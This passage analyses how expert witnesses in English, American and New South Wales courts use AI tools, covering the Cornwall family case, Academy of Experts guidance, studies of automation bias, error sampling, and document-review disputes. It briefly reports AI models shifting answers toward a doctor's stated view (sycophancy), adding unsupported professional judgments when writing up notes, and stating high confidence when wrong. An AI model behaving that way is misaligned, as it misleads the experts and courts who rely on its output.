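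The mild response seems right, because nobody disputed that the defendant was taking part, and the word "polished" suggests that a member of staff had written something first. The prosecutor's other complaint was arguably more important. The report lacked formal proof that the defendant had completed his orientation, and removing the chatbot's sentence would not supply it.

Opposing parties are unlikely to find many more of these comments, because an expert can delete them in seconds and a tool that edits text inside the document may not leave any. A report without them may have had as little oversight as the ones in *Cornwall*.

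### From presentation to authorship

Flexman described a sliding scale of AI use, from acceptable to unacceptable. The judge had no significant problem with Copilot transcribing speech or correcting grammar and spelling, and treated improvements to language and presentation as low risk. AI authorship is at the unacceptable end. The judge accepted that it is not always easy to tell where help with presentation becomes authorship, but thought that generating an entire report from notes strayed into authorship.

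It counted in the expert's favour that the source material was hers and that she had not asked Copilot to write a report on its own. Against that, the AI produced the analysis, subheadings, layout, construction and development. The subheadings and layout should matter very little, because many experts use a template for them. The analysis should matter much more, because it is what the court asks an expert to provide.

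A tool can add analysis even when it is only meant to be "writing up" notes. Suppose a social worker writes these notes on a father's supervised visits: "Late for 3 of 8. Children ran to him. Brought no food." A chatbot might turn them into "The father's inconsistent attendance indicates difficulty in prioritising the children's needs, although they have a secure attachment to him."

The notes contain three observations, but the new sentence drops one and adds two professional judgments. The father may have been late because of the buses, and assessing attachment normally takes more than watching children greet a parent. If the social worker had already reached both judgments but not written them down, the sentence could fairly express her opinion. If she first saw them in the draft, she would need to go back and check whether the evidence supported them. A reader of the report cannot tell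 which happened.

How much of the reasoning comes from the tool depends on what the notes contain. A tool given thirty pages that set out each option for the children, with reasons, would have little to do except arrange and rephrase, whereas one given a page of observations would have to supply nearly all the reasoning. Flexman found that the analysis was AI-generated, which suggests that this expert's notes were closer to a page of observations.

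A family judge has used AI to generate whole documents without this problem. In *Re B*, the Law Society Gazette reports, Judge Hesford finished her judgment and then used a secure judicial tool based on Copilot to produce two simpler versions for parents with learning and cognitive difficulties. Everyone in the case agreed to this. The tool wrote every word of the simpler versions, but Hesford had already set out her full reasoning in the judgment, so anyone who doubted a sentence could check it against the original. It makes more sense to measure how much of the reasoning existed before the tool was used than to measure only the share of AI text, which would make her summaries look as bad as the report in *Cornwall*.

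Flexman also thought that using AI could be like involving another person, depending on what it did. Like the civil rules, the family rules require experts to name whoever carried out a test or examination, and they also cover interviews. The judge took this to show the need for a clear and direct line of accountability.

The comparison with a junior colleague is a good reason for disclosure. If a colleague had written the report from the expert's notes, the parents' lawyers would want to know, and would ask what the colleague had added. The comparison is less useful for deciding how well the expert must know the draft, because a court can call a colleague to explain a sentence but cannot call Copilot. Only the expert can answer for anything the tool contributed, so an expert needs to know an AI-written draft better than one by a trusted colleague.

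### Does a different voice mean a different author?

Flexman was also concerned about the report's tone and language. After hearing the expert give evidence, the judge found that they differed markedly from the expert's own, which created a significant gap between her "voice and opinion" and the report.

One can object that this penalises better prose. Few people talk the way they write, and an expert under cross-examination is likely to be nervous. An expert who is dyslexic or works in a second language may speak hesitantly about a subject they know well. Such experts also gain the most from software that tidies their sentences. Before chatbots, a good secretary or editor could have produced the same contrast between a written report and spoken evidence.

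The objection is stronger because Flexman accepted the use of AI to improve language. That use is meant to make a report sound less like its author, so a difference in tone cannot show whether an expert stayed on the acceptable side of the scale. The difference was hardly needed as evidence of authorship in this case, because the social worker had already said that AI generated the report.

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful, easier to digest" than unaided ones, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). But a judge can assess the argument in a submission regardless of who thought of it, whereas evidence depends on the person giving it.

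Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The transcript was real, as were the notes in *Cornwall*, but a court reads a victim's statement to learn, in the victim's own words, how the crime affected them.

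In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), the High Court took a similar view of much lighter editing. Two witnesses said they had written their own first drafts and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* reports that they did not give the court those drafts, and that the judge saw "no good reason" for them to have used ChatGPT at all. The judge gave their statements less weight. Flexman would apparently have accepted the same use by an expert.

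That difference between the two cases is defensible. A witness to a conversation is useful for what he remembers, so changing "he seemed annoyed" to "he was hostile" changes his account. Courts rely on an expert for her reasoning, which she can word in several ways without altering it. But editing can still change an expert's meaning. Replacing "she told me she sometimes shouts" with the more professional-sounding "she struggles with emotional regulation", for example, changes the finding.

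Voice is better evidence when people do not understand the words presented as their own. *Whose Words Are They Anyway?*, by the barrister Shan Parker, describes a dispute over money after a divorce in which someone without a lawyer had prepared hundreds of questions for the other side, many of them apparently with AI. When the lawyers went through the questions, it became clear that this person did not understand some of the terms or the point of some of the questions. The hearing had been listed for one hour and took considerably longer.

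A lawyer could test an expert in the same way. If a report refers to "secure attachment", the expert should be able to explain, without the report, what she saw that led her to use the term and what she would have seen if the attachment were insecure. It would not matter if she explained it in short, untidy sentences. A court that still wanted to compare styles should compare the report with ones she wrote before she had Copilot, rather than with her speech. Comparing it with her notes would be better still. *Godwin* is a good reason for any witness to keep notes and the first draft.

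### Would the evidence have failed without AI?

Flexman found that the expert's written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought, and treated this as a separate problem from the AI use. The reports had other faults, but the judge could not tell whether they came from the AI or from the notes. The decision that her evidence deserved no significant weight rested on both the AI use and the lack of rigour, so it is impossible to say how much weight a careful expert's evidence would have lost if she had used Copilot in the same way.

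In *Celsius*, Judge Glenn excluded Faraj's AI-written report but found his live testimony useful. In *Cornwall*, Flexman could not rely on live testimony in place of the report, because the expert's answers in court were also unclear. Clear answers could have shown that the expert had thought the case through and that only the document was defective.

The two problems may have been connected. Writing a report makes its author notice when two observations conflict or a conclusion has no support. *AI transcription in social work records*, a comment by the law firm Browne Jacobson, cites Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers as saying that time spent on notes can be a chance to reflect on a case. An expert who goes straight from notes to a finished report loses some of that time, and may not find out what she doesn't understand until a lawyer asks. It is just as possible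 that the social worker's thinking was unclear from the start and that she turned to Copilot because the report was hard to write.

Browne Jacobson also points out that a social worker who writes up notes late in the evening, exhausted by a large caseload, will not reflect much either. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in BASW's magazine, quotes interviews in which one social worker said that AI had halved their workload and another said that they used to work into the early hours. If the time saved goes into another visit to the family, the court may get better evidence, but social workers risk legal action if what the AI writes is inaccurate.

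Flexman gave the evidence less weight instead of excluding it, which suits a court with no jury. The judge could still use any observation that other evidence confirmed, such as an account of a visit that matched the council's own records. But the parents and children lose most of the benefit of an outside assessment. Commissioning another would take time, and the law generally expects courts to finish this type of case within 26 weeks.

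### The Academy of Experts guidance

Flexman referred to guidance from the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses founded in 1987. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* says that the Academy published it on 30 January 2026, with a foreword by Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court. It is advice, so an expert who ignores it does not automatically break a rule. But experts had little else to go on, as Tanna and Bridge, in *AI in the witness box*, point out. (Minesh Tanna, a solicitor, led the project.)

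"Adequate human oversight" is the first safeguard in the Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It means that experts do not over-rely on the technology and satisfy themselves that its output is "appropriate, reliable and accurate". The Academy suggests regularly testing the tool or checking its output. The effort should be proportionate, so arranging documents is unlikely to need any checking, but oversight is particularly important for high-risk purposes and for generative AI.

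The guidance sorts uses into three categories:

| Category | Examples | What the expert should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Outsourcing the expert's work completely; a use that the expert's contract forbids; putting confidential case data into a public tool | Not use AI for this |
| High-risk | Generating the opinion or other substantive content; material analysis behind the opinion; recreating scenarios | Tell the instructing lawyers first and make sure that neither they nor the client objects |
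| Low-risk | Research; summaries that are unlikely to be material analysis; corrections to grammar and basic style; organising documents | Be ready to explain it under cross-examination, even if there was no need to tell the lawyers |

These categories are only a starting point. For example, research is normally low-risk, but the Academy warns that it might be high-risk if the expert knows nothing about the topic.

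The *Cornwall* report is hard to place in this scheme. The main text prohibits "complete outsourcing", which does not describe an expert who did her own fieldwork, and it lists generating substantive content as high-risk, which matches Flexman's description of a higher-risk approach. But a table of examples at the end is much stricter. It rates using AI to write an entire expert report, "even if edited afterwards", as prohibited or extreme, a clear violation of the expert's duties that "cannot be justified". On that reading, the expert in *Cornwall* did something forbidden, and more careful editing would not have made it acceptable.

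The main text seems too lenient. It treats AI that generates "the expert's opinion" as a risk to manage, but an opinion that a tool generated is not the expert's unless she works through the evidence and reaches it herself. The table seems too strict about an expert who writes out all her reasons, has AI turn them into a readable report and checks every line. A short note elsewhere in the table, that the "opinion must be their own", states the principle better.

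The strict reading would also apply to a practice that some councils now teach. Apolitical's *Lancashire County Council using AI to reduce administrative time in social care* describes social workers who use Copilot to write the first draft of a report, then check it, amend it and add details about the person concerned. They still meet the person and speak to relatives. Council staff are not independent experts, who owe the court a special duty, but an independent social worker who learned to work this way could easily do the same when writing an expert report.

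One weakness of the definition of oversight is that it depends on experts satisfying themselves. In *Celsius*, Faraj had read his report, and in *Cornwall*, the expert said she had verified all the content of hers, so both may have been satisfied. Outsiders need something they can inspect, so the Academy's advice on records is probably the most useful part of the guidance.

It tells experts to write down why they used AI, why they chose a particular tool and which part of the work they used it for. They should keep a running record of how they used the output, what problems they met and what safeguards they applied, in enough detail for a court to understand each step. For high-risk purposes, the record should include specific instructions or prompts. Experts should be prepared to disclose all this in the proceedings. If the expert in *Cornwall* had kept such a record, the court could have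 compared her notes and prompt with the report and seen how much of the analysis was new.

The Academy is less definite about whether experts should tell the court they used AI without being asked. It says they should find out whether their duties or the court's rules require it, and discuss it with their lawyers if unsure. They should also find out whether members of their team have used AI, advice that would have helped Faraj.

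### One report, three uses

In this invented example, an orthopaedic surgeon has to say whether a fall in a warehouse caused a worker's back pain. She uses AI to transcribe her dictated notes of the examination, reduce 800 pages of medical records to a timeline, and draft the section on causation from her bullet points. The last two columns show one way to apply the guidance.

| AI use | Risk | Check | Record |
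|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Low | Read it through and replay the passages that matter | The tool and the date |
| Timeline | High in this case | Open the record behind each entry, then look for missing entries | The prompt, the output and the corrections |
| Causation section | High in the main text, extreme in the table | Trace each reason to the bullet points and the medical evidence | The dated bullet points, the prompt, the first draft and the edits |

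Transcription is low-risk, but the surgeon still has to review it. If she dictated "no back pain before the fall" and the software typed "known back pain before the fall", that one word would reverse the history. She could prevent this by replaying just the parts of the recording about earlier symptoms, the fall and the pain since.

The timeline is more than the kind of summary that the guidance usually treats as low-risk, because the main dispute is likely to be whether the worker already had a bad back. If it has 60 entries and each takes two minutes to compare with the records, the surgeon can check them all in two hours, but that would not reveal a missing visit to the doctor four years earlier for "lumbar strain". She could search the records for words such as "back", "lumbar" and "sciatica", and then read the five years before the fall in full, in case the search misses handwritten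 pages. She can reasonably skip the childhood vaccinations.

The causation section needs the most care. Suppose the surgeon's bullet points say that the pain began on the day of the fall, that there is no earlier back trouble in the records and that a scan shows a damaged disc. The draft covers all three and adds that the lack of wear in the rest of the spine points to an injury. That is a good argument if the rest of the spine is free of wear. She has to look at the scan again, and if she sees wear that is normal for the worker's age, she must delete the sentence and consider whether the wear weakens her own opinion. If she agrees with the sentence, she can keep it, but her record should show that the tool suggested it.

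She should also have told her instructing lawyers before she asked for the draft, and they might well have objected. She could probably write a section of two or three pages herself in less time than it takes to get their agreement, check the draft and document her changes.

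## How well people catch a model's errors, and how sampling measures them

A surgeon who checks an AI-drafted report against the medical records can still miss a mistake. Courts and the Academy of Experts generally assume that a qualified person who reviews a tool's output carefully will find its errors. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on doctors, and wrong advice from a machine led many of them to wrong answers. When there is too much output to read in full, an expert can check a random sample, but the result still depends on how many errors the checker notices.

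### Doctors who received flawed advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The fluent, confident text of generative AI may make the bias stronger, an effect the review describes as plausible but untested.

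*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

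Doctors given error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given flawed ones. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also got three good ones. If its doctors matched the other group's 90.5% on those three cases, they must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations to average about 76% overall. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

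The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were alone.

Expert witnesses, by contrast, usually have far more than twelve and a half minutes for each question, and they know an opponent will look for mistakes. A good current model would also be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. The remaining errors may not be easier to catch, though, because someone who has found nothing wrong in the first fifty outputs may read the fifty-first less carefully.

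### Does experience protect an expert?

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones but still misjudged most of the mammograms where the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, and inexperienced ones 19.8%. When it was right, the figures were 82.3% and 79.7%.

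Specialists can also wrongly reject a model's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a diagnosis from an image, saw an AI classifier's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time and senior trainees 84%. But when clinicians rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 32% of cases. An expert who often overrules a tool may therefore not be supervising it well.

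Cases where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong are more worrying for a court. In these cases, clinicians gave up 13 correct diagnoses and kept at most 33, so they abandoned at least 28% of them, even though they had committed to their answers beforehand.

There seems to be no comparable trial of practising lawyers, accountants or auditors. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, James Bryan Williams (2026) writes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail but not how likely people are to notice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) give one reason errors may be hard to notice. They put 60 cases on Indian contract law to three chatbots and counted the wrong answers given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for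 Meta AI, so a reader could not rely on the tool to state low confidence when it was wrong.

Applying the medical results to other experts involves some guesswork. An accountant who recalculates a figure has a more definite check than a doctor who weighs a diagnosis, and may well catch more errors. A psychologist who reviews an AI summary of a parent's behaviour seems much closer to the doctors in these studies.

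### What makes checking better

The most common advice is probably to form an opinion before consulting AI, as Lehnert did in the splitting maul case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether the order matters with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, and those who used only conventional sources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

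That result is less discouraging than it looks, because the trial mainly measured how much doctors gain from good advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. A doctor who deferred to the AI would do well in such a trial, so a test of oversight needs cases where the AI is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's answers shifted towards the doctor's when it was given the doctor's answer first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Sycophancy could explain this. Whatever the cause, an expert who wants an independent second opinion should leave the first one out of the prompt.

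*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on other ways to stop people from automatically accepting an AI's output. Making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation has reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But three such methods failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Courts often ask psychiatrists about that risk, so a judge should not take too much reassurance from a note of the expert's first impression.

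Across five studies with 731 participants, an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task without it. This suggests that an expert should ask a tool for page numbers rather than reasons. A page number beside each entry in a medical timeline lets the surgeon check the entry in seconds, whereas a persuasive explanation gives her more to verify.

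Looking for the assumptions behind an answer also seems to help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people did writing tasks with AI and reviewed its plan for each task. Of the methods tested, making them examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load.

A warning about the particular case can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the same doctors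 saw both the benchmark accuracy and the traffic lights, the trial cannot separate their effects. The light could turn green for a wrong answer if the other models make the same mistake.

### Why reading the draft is not enough

How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on how many sources they open. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI drafts about company accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Without lookups, people might do better than the AI did, since an accountant may recognise an implausible figure. But if a draft gives revenue as $41 million instead of $47 million, the wrong figure may look plausible.

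The experiment's prices also give a simple way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Each lookup costs 3 minutes, so checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, and a missed error costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check then pays whenever the chance of an error exceeds

27 / 600 = 4.5%

If a missed error would waste 100 hours, which is plausible in a lawsuit, the threshold falls to 0.45%. So even an expert with a very accurate tool may have good reason to check every figure that matters.

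Several AI reviewers together catch more errors than one does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

More reviewers probably also mean more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal citations, with an F1 score of 55.0%. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, so if it was calculated in the usual way from these totals, only about 41% of the warnings were correct. A person who has to dismiss three false warnings for every two real ones may start to dismiss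 the real ones too.

Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That is true of the unclear service notes in the 3M example, but slightly too strong as a general rule. A specialist may notice that a report on back pain doesn't mention earlier injuries, and can search for them without rewriting the whole report.

### If 300 outputs contain no error

Suppose an expert has AI read 50,000 customer complaints and mark those that mention a brake fault. Checking all of them would defeat the purpose, so the expert checks 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is

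(1 − p)^300

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 1%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because a higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, here 3/300. The expert can say that the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for as many as 500 wrong classifications.

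The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. A clean sample is much weaker evidence if the checker misses many of them. If the checker catches only 60% of errors, the chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − 0.6p)^300, because an error shows up only if it is both present and noticed. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%, which is roughly 830 complaints.

An expert can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the sample without telling the checker which ones they are. If the checker finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but with so few planted errors, a true rate as low as 36% would be consistent with that result. At a 36% catch rate, the upper bound on the tool's error rate would be about 2.8%. The planted errors also have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

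Even a low error rate can distort the answer if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 complaints mention a brake fault, and the tool wrongly counts another 500. It has classified 99% of the complaints correctly but overstated the number of brake faults by half. The expert should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately, and check extra samples from the group that matters most.

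### Comparing the tool with human coders

Jones, Mattson and Shakotko (2025), in *AI Use In Class Actions Comes With Risks And Rewards*, suggest a related method for experts who use AI to classify advertisements, reviews or social media posts. If no public benchmark fits the task, people classify a small part of the data themselves, and the expert compares their answers with the AI's. They should work without seeing the AI's answers, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to agree with it, and the expert would mistake that agreement for accuracy.

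As Jones and colleagues note, humans make errors too, so the rate of agreement is only an approximation. Suppose that a person and an AI each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of the questions. An opponent could point to the 9.5% disagreement, although the AI's error rate is only 5%. The comparison can also flatter the tool, because a person and an AI that are both fooled by sarcasm will agree on the same wrong answers. A second person can code the same items independently, and a specialist can then resolve the disagreements.

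In *Bertuccelli v. Universal City Studios* (2020), a copyright case in a Louisiana federal court, an expert used facial recognition software to assess whether people would confuse a basketball team's mascot, the King Cake Baby, with the killer's mask in the *Happy Death Day* films. According to Jones and colleagues, the expert described the tools in depth, including how reliable they were compared with humans, and the court refused to exclude the analysis. The software was not generative AI, but a similar comparison with humans would help a judge assess a language model.

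### What a filter leaves out

If AI selects documents for an expert to read, the errors that matter most are the relevant documents it discards, which nobody reads. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the filter kept, and precision is the share of kept documents that are relevant.

Suppose a filter keeps 5,000 of 100,000 documents. The expert reads these and finds that 4,000 are relevant. An assistant then reads a random 1,000 of the 95,000 discarded documents and finds 10 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. This gives the following estimates:

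| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 4,000 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Not relevant | 1,000 | 94,050 | 95,050 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 4,000/5,000, or 80%, and recall is 4,000/4,950, or about 81%. The discarded pile is so large that an elusion rate of only 1% means the filter has missed almost a fifth of the relevant documents.

The estimate is also uncertain, because finding 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a recall of about 70% to 90%. The expert could narrow that range with a larger sample, and CLF could still take one in the Connecticut case. If the assistant recognises only 60% of the relevant documents, the best estimate of recall falls to about 72%.

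Recall gives every relevant document equal weight. The missing fifth might be 950 copies of a newsletter, or it might include a memo that would change the expert's opinion. Someone should therefore read the relevant documents found in the sample as well as count them.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in California had to decide how much of this information one side must give the other when AI selects documents for production. Subscribers had accused LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn planned to narrow its documents with 25 search strings, which left 204,444. It would then use Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a large language model, to decide which of those were responsive to the plaintiffs' requests.

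An order in the case already required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review, the older practice of sorting documents with software. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn named the tool in May. After the plaintiffs asked for more, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final decisions, and that people would review samples from each category.

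The plaintiffs wanted the elusion estimates, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. They also wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run the tool on the complete files of 19 employees. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests in an order signed on June 30. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) gives two reasons she refused the figures. LinkedIn had already disclosed what the earlier order required. Courts also disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands to investigate how the other side searched, unless there is a "specific deficiency" in what that side produced, and the size of the document collection did not count as one.

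Retired magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls Beeler's decision the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. He had approved the older kind of software in *Da Silva Moore*. Beeler accepted generative AI only in a weak sense, because the plaintiffs never challenged the use of the tool to make those decisions. She found the disclosure of human sampling sufficient but did not find that LinkedIn's samples were large enough or that the tool had performed well.

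ComplexDiscovery points out that only LinkedIn can measure elusion, because only LinkedIn has the discarded documents, but the plaintiffs must show a specific gap before they can see the figure. If the tool discarded 180,000 documents, an elusion rate of 1% would mean it missed 1,800 relevant ones, and the plaintiffs might have no sign of them. They could still look for indirect evidence, such as an email that replies to a message LinkedIn never produced.

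Parties can avoid this by agreeing on terms at the start. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* reports that both sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to share their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in *Gormsen v. Meta* (2025) to either require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal was comfortable with AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks.

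### Why an expert's opinion may need more

An expert should not expect to rely on *Schulte* to withhold an error rate. The lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies only that a reasonable inquiry supports it, and the other side draws its own conclusions from the documents. An expert gives the court a conclusion, and under Rule 702 the side calling the expert must show that the method was reliable. The objection to discovery on discovery is also much weaker here, because an expert's method is part of the evidence.

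Williams explains that document review has a closed population, so recall and precision describe how well the whole job went. A generated report is a single piece of writing, and a low error rate on other reports does not establish that it is right. A production may still be reasonable if a reviewer wrongly discards one of 200,000 documents, but an expert's whole opinion on causation may be wrong if the report misstates the date of the first symptom.

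A production arguably deserves the stricter standard. The other side can cross-examine an expert, but it may never learn that a missing memo exists, and that memo could decide the case. This is a strong reason to share elusion figures, which takes little extra work once someone has done the sampling, but a weaker reason to check every document. Two of the LinkedIn employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, and Rule 26 requires judges to weigh the cost of discovery against its likely benefit.

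When an expert uses AI to choose the evidence, both kinds of error are possible. The expert should report the filter's recall with its uncertainty, and then defend the opinion separately. A recall of 81% might be enough for a historian who wants to know what a company generally believed about sea-level rise, but it would not support a claim that nobody there ever raised the subject.

### A language model as the judge of test results

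In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, also in the Northern District of California, authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and Mosaic for allegedly copying their books. Their expert says that an AI model memorised the authors' works and styles. A dispute before Judge Charles Breyer concerns the expert's use of a language model to do the evaluation itself.

Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports the defendants' argument that a witness prompted ChatGPT and parroted its outputs, which does not make him an expert. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reported the response on August 18, in what is apparently the same dispute. The authors in the case say that their witness is an expert in training and using language models, that his "LLM-as-judge" method easily meets the standard for admissibility, and that relying on a language model for testing is no reason to exclude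 him.

Researchers use a second model as a judge when they have too many outputs to grade by hand. They collect answers from the model they want to test, give each answer to the judge with written criteria and often a reference text, and ask for a score or a yes-or-no verdict. They then add up the results, so the judge's mistakes are included in the total.

Suppose the judge model decides that 600 of 5,000 outputs, or 12%, imitate an author's style. Human readers who have not seen its verdicts then code a random sample. They find that the judge model flags 90% of real imitations, but also 8% of the other outputs. The corrected share of imitations is

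(share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) ≈ 4.9%

The corrected figure is about 244 outputs instead of 600, and about 380 of the judge model's 600 verdicts of imitation would be wrong. The expert could report the corrected figure only if someone had done the human coding. Without it, neither the expert nor the court could tell whether 12% was a good estimate.

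Whether an expert needs a judge model also depends on the question. Ordinary software can find a copied sentence by comparing an output with the book, and anyone can repeat the comparison. Style is harder to judge because readers may reasonably disagree about it. A judge model that matches one person's taste would therefore not be enough, and the expert has to define what counts as imitation and measure how often human readers agree with each other.

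The defendants' charge of parroting would be strong if the expert merely asked ChatGPT whether the model had memorised the books and repeated its answer, but much weaker if he designed the test, wrote the criteria and compared the verdicts with human coding. His peers' use of the method supports him under the *Kumho* standard, which requires the same rigour in court as in ordinary professional work, but only if he validated the judge model as a careful researcher would. According to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page on the case, Breyer has moved the hearing on the expert challenges from October 30 to December 18, 2026, so he has not yet decided which description fits.

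## Rules that ban, declare or test AI use: New South Wales, England and the United States

A court can ask how well an expert checked an AI tool only if it knows that the expert used one. Faraj admitted using AI, the social worker in *Cornwall* left Copilot's comments in her reports, and Autenrieth's list of sources revealed his use. Some rule-makers do not want courts to depend on admissions or accidental disclosure. New South Wales requires experts to get a court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. In England, an official advisory body wants experts to declare AI use that affected the substance of their evidence. American rule-makers have drafted a reliability test for AI output, but it would apply only when no expert presents the output, so it would not have covered Faraj or Autenrieth.

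### Permission in New South Wales

Chief Justice Andrew Bell of New South Wales issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in November 2024 and revised it in January 2025, according to *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, a commentary by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The practice note took effect in the Supreme Court on 3 February 2025. The District Court adopted it from the same day in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), and the Local Court adopted it from 12 January 2026 in its own *Practice Note*.

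The note bars experts from using generative AI to "draft or prepare the content" of a report, or any part of one, without leave (the court's advance permission). The Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* contains the same ban, directly after a reminder that experts must state their opinion and their reasoning process. This placement suggests that the ban exists because the court may not be getting the expert's own reasoning if a tool writes it. Software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech or helps with formatting does not count as generative AI under the note.

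An expert who wants leave to use AI must describe the proposed use and its benefit, name the program and version, and identify the documents that would go into it. If the court grants leave, the report must state which parts the expert prepared with AI and with which program. The expert must also attach a record of that use, such as the prompts and settings, unless the court orders otherwise. Practice Source's *Australia* adds that the expert should verify any references, and that in professional negligence cases the parties should raise AI use at the first hearing on how the case will run. Lawyers must tell experts about these requirements when instructing them.

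The attached record would have avoided most of the argument in Connecticut and Nevada, because an expert in New South Wales knows from the start that the other side will probably see the prompts. Autenrieth probably would not have typed "show how 3M is 0% at fault" if he had expected to attach the prompt to his report.

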